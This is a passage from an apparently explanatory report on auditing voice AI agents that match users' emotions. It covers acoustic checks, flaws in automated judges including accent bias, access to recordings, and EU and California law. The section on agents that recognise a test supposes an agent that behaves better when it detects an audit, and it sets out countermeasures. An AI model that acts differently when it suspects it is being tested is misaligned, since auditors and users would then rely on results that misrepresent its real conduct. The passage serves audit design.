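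An outsider can check an agent's speech without emotion software by measuring its pitch, loudness and speed. Dindar and colleagues correlated these measures in their system's replies with the emotion the system was given. Higher arousal went with faster speech (a correlation of 0.29) and louder speech (0.19). If an emotion scorer rates an agent as increasingly angry but its pitch, loudness and speed don't change, someone should listen to the recordings.

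Language models that judge whether a reply suits the user's tone need testing too. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) proposes giving a judge the same words in two tones and asking it to choose between two candidate replies. A judge that uses tone should change its choice when the tone changes. The paper then tests separately whether the judge can name the emotion and whether it can choose the right reply when told the emotion. Some judges could do both but still chose wrongly when they had to combine the two steps.

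People find some of these judgements hard too. Miller and colleagues' human listeners had a median accuracy of 63% on single utterances, where guessing would give 50%. On longer conversations, where the right reply depended on what had frustrated the user, every listener scored at least 87%. The single-utterance scores may be low because the emotions were hard to hear or because both replies were acceptable. Either way, a price or a yes-or-no action is safer to score.

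Automated judges can also understate a problem. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to present the same words in six English accents across 2,880 interactions. Automated judges rated the replies to Eastern European accents as less helpful, and human raters saw stronger differences between accents than the judges did. For VoxParity, an automated judge helped check whether the recordings conveyed the intended cue, but it agreed with people on only a third of 61 clips.

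### Agents that recognise a test

A company could program its agent to behave better when it detects an audit, as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during tests. A language model might also detect the audit without being programmed to. Detection would be easy if the auditor played the same studio recordings hundreds of times from one phone number.

The auditor can make the test calls harder to detect by using many speakers, ordinary phones and background noise, and by spreading the calls over several weeks. People should make some of the calls live. The strongest check is to compare the slope from test calls with the slope from real ones. A large gap would need an explanation, although it could arise from differences between real callers and actors.

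Testing through a developer interface isn't enough, because the finished product may have different instructions, a different voice or an extra emotion detector. Companies also update their agents and give different users different versions. An audit result therefore applies to the version tested on that date, and the auditor should repeat the test calls after major updates.

### Access to the agent and its records

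To run the behaviour and substance tests, an auditor needs only an account or a phone number, and permission to record and to make repeated calls. A company's terms of service may forbid automated testing, so a legal exemption for auditors would help. For a bank's agent, the auditor also needs test accounts with fictional payments, or volunteers willing to use their own accounts.

To study real calls, the auditor needs timed recordings, not just transcripts, with the two speakers on separate channels. The auditor also needs the agent's version and instructions for each call, and a record of what users bought or disclosed. For the outcome test, the auditor also needs to control which users get the matching.

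Recordings of calls raise privacy problems, because a voice can identify the caller and the call may be about a debt or a death. The company could calculate arousal scores on its own computers and release only those, but the auditor would then have to trust its calculations. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to supply the software and check a random sample of calls on the company's premises, with the callers' consent.

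Existing laws give regulators more access than they give outsiders. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities can demand documentation and the data used to develop high-risk systems, and in some circumstances source code. Companies must also keep automatic logs from these systems for at least six months, but the logs don't have to include recordings of callers. These duties begin in December 2027.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to some data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines, so it leaves out a bank's phone line and probably most companion apps. European data protection law lets people request copies of their own data, usually including recorded calls, so researchers could ask volunteers to request their recordings and donate them. The donations could provide enough calls for a lead-lag analysis, although volunteers may not be typical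 users.

In California, users harmed by a violation of the companion law can sue, and a court could order the company to hand over its records. But that would come only after the harm, and the records might stay confidential. No law in the EU or the United States appears to give independent researchers the right to switch off matching for a random group of a company's users. For now, outsiders can run that experiment at full scale only if a regulator orders it or the company agrees.
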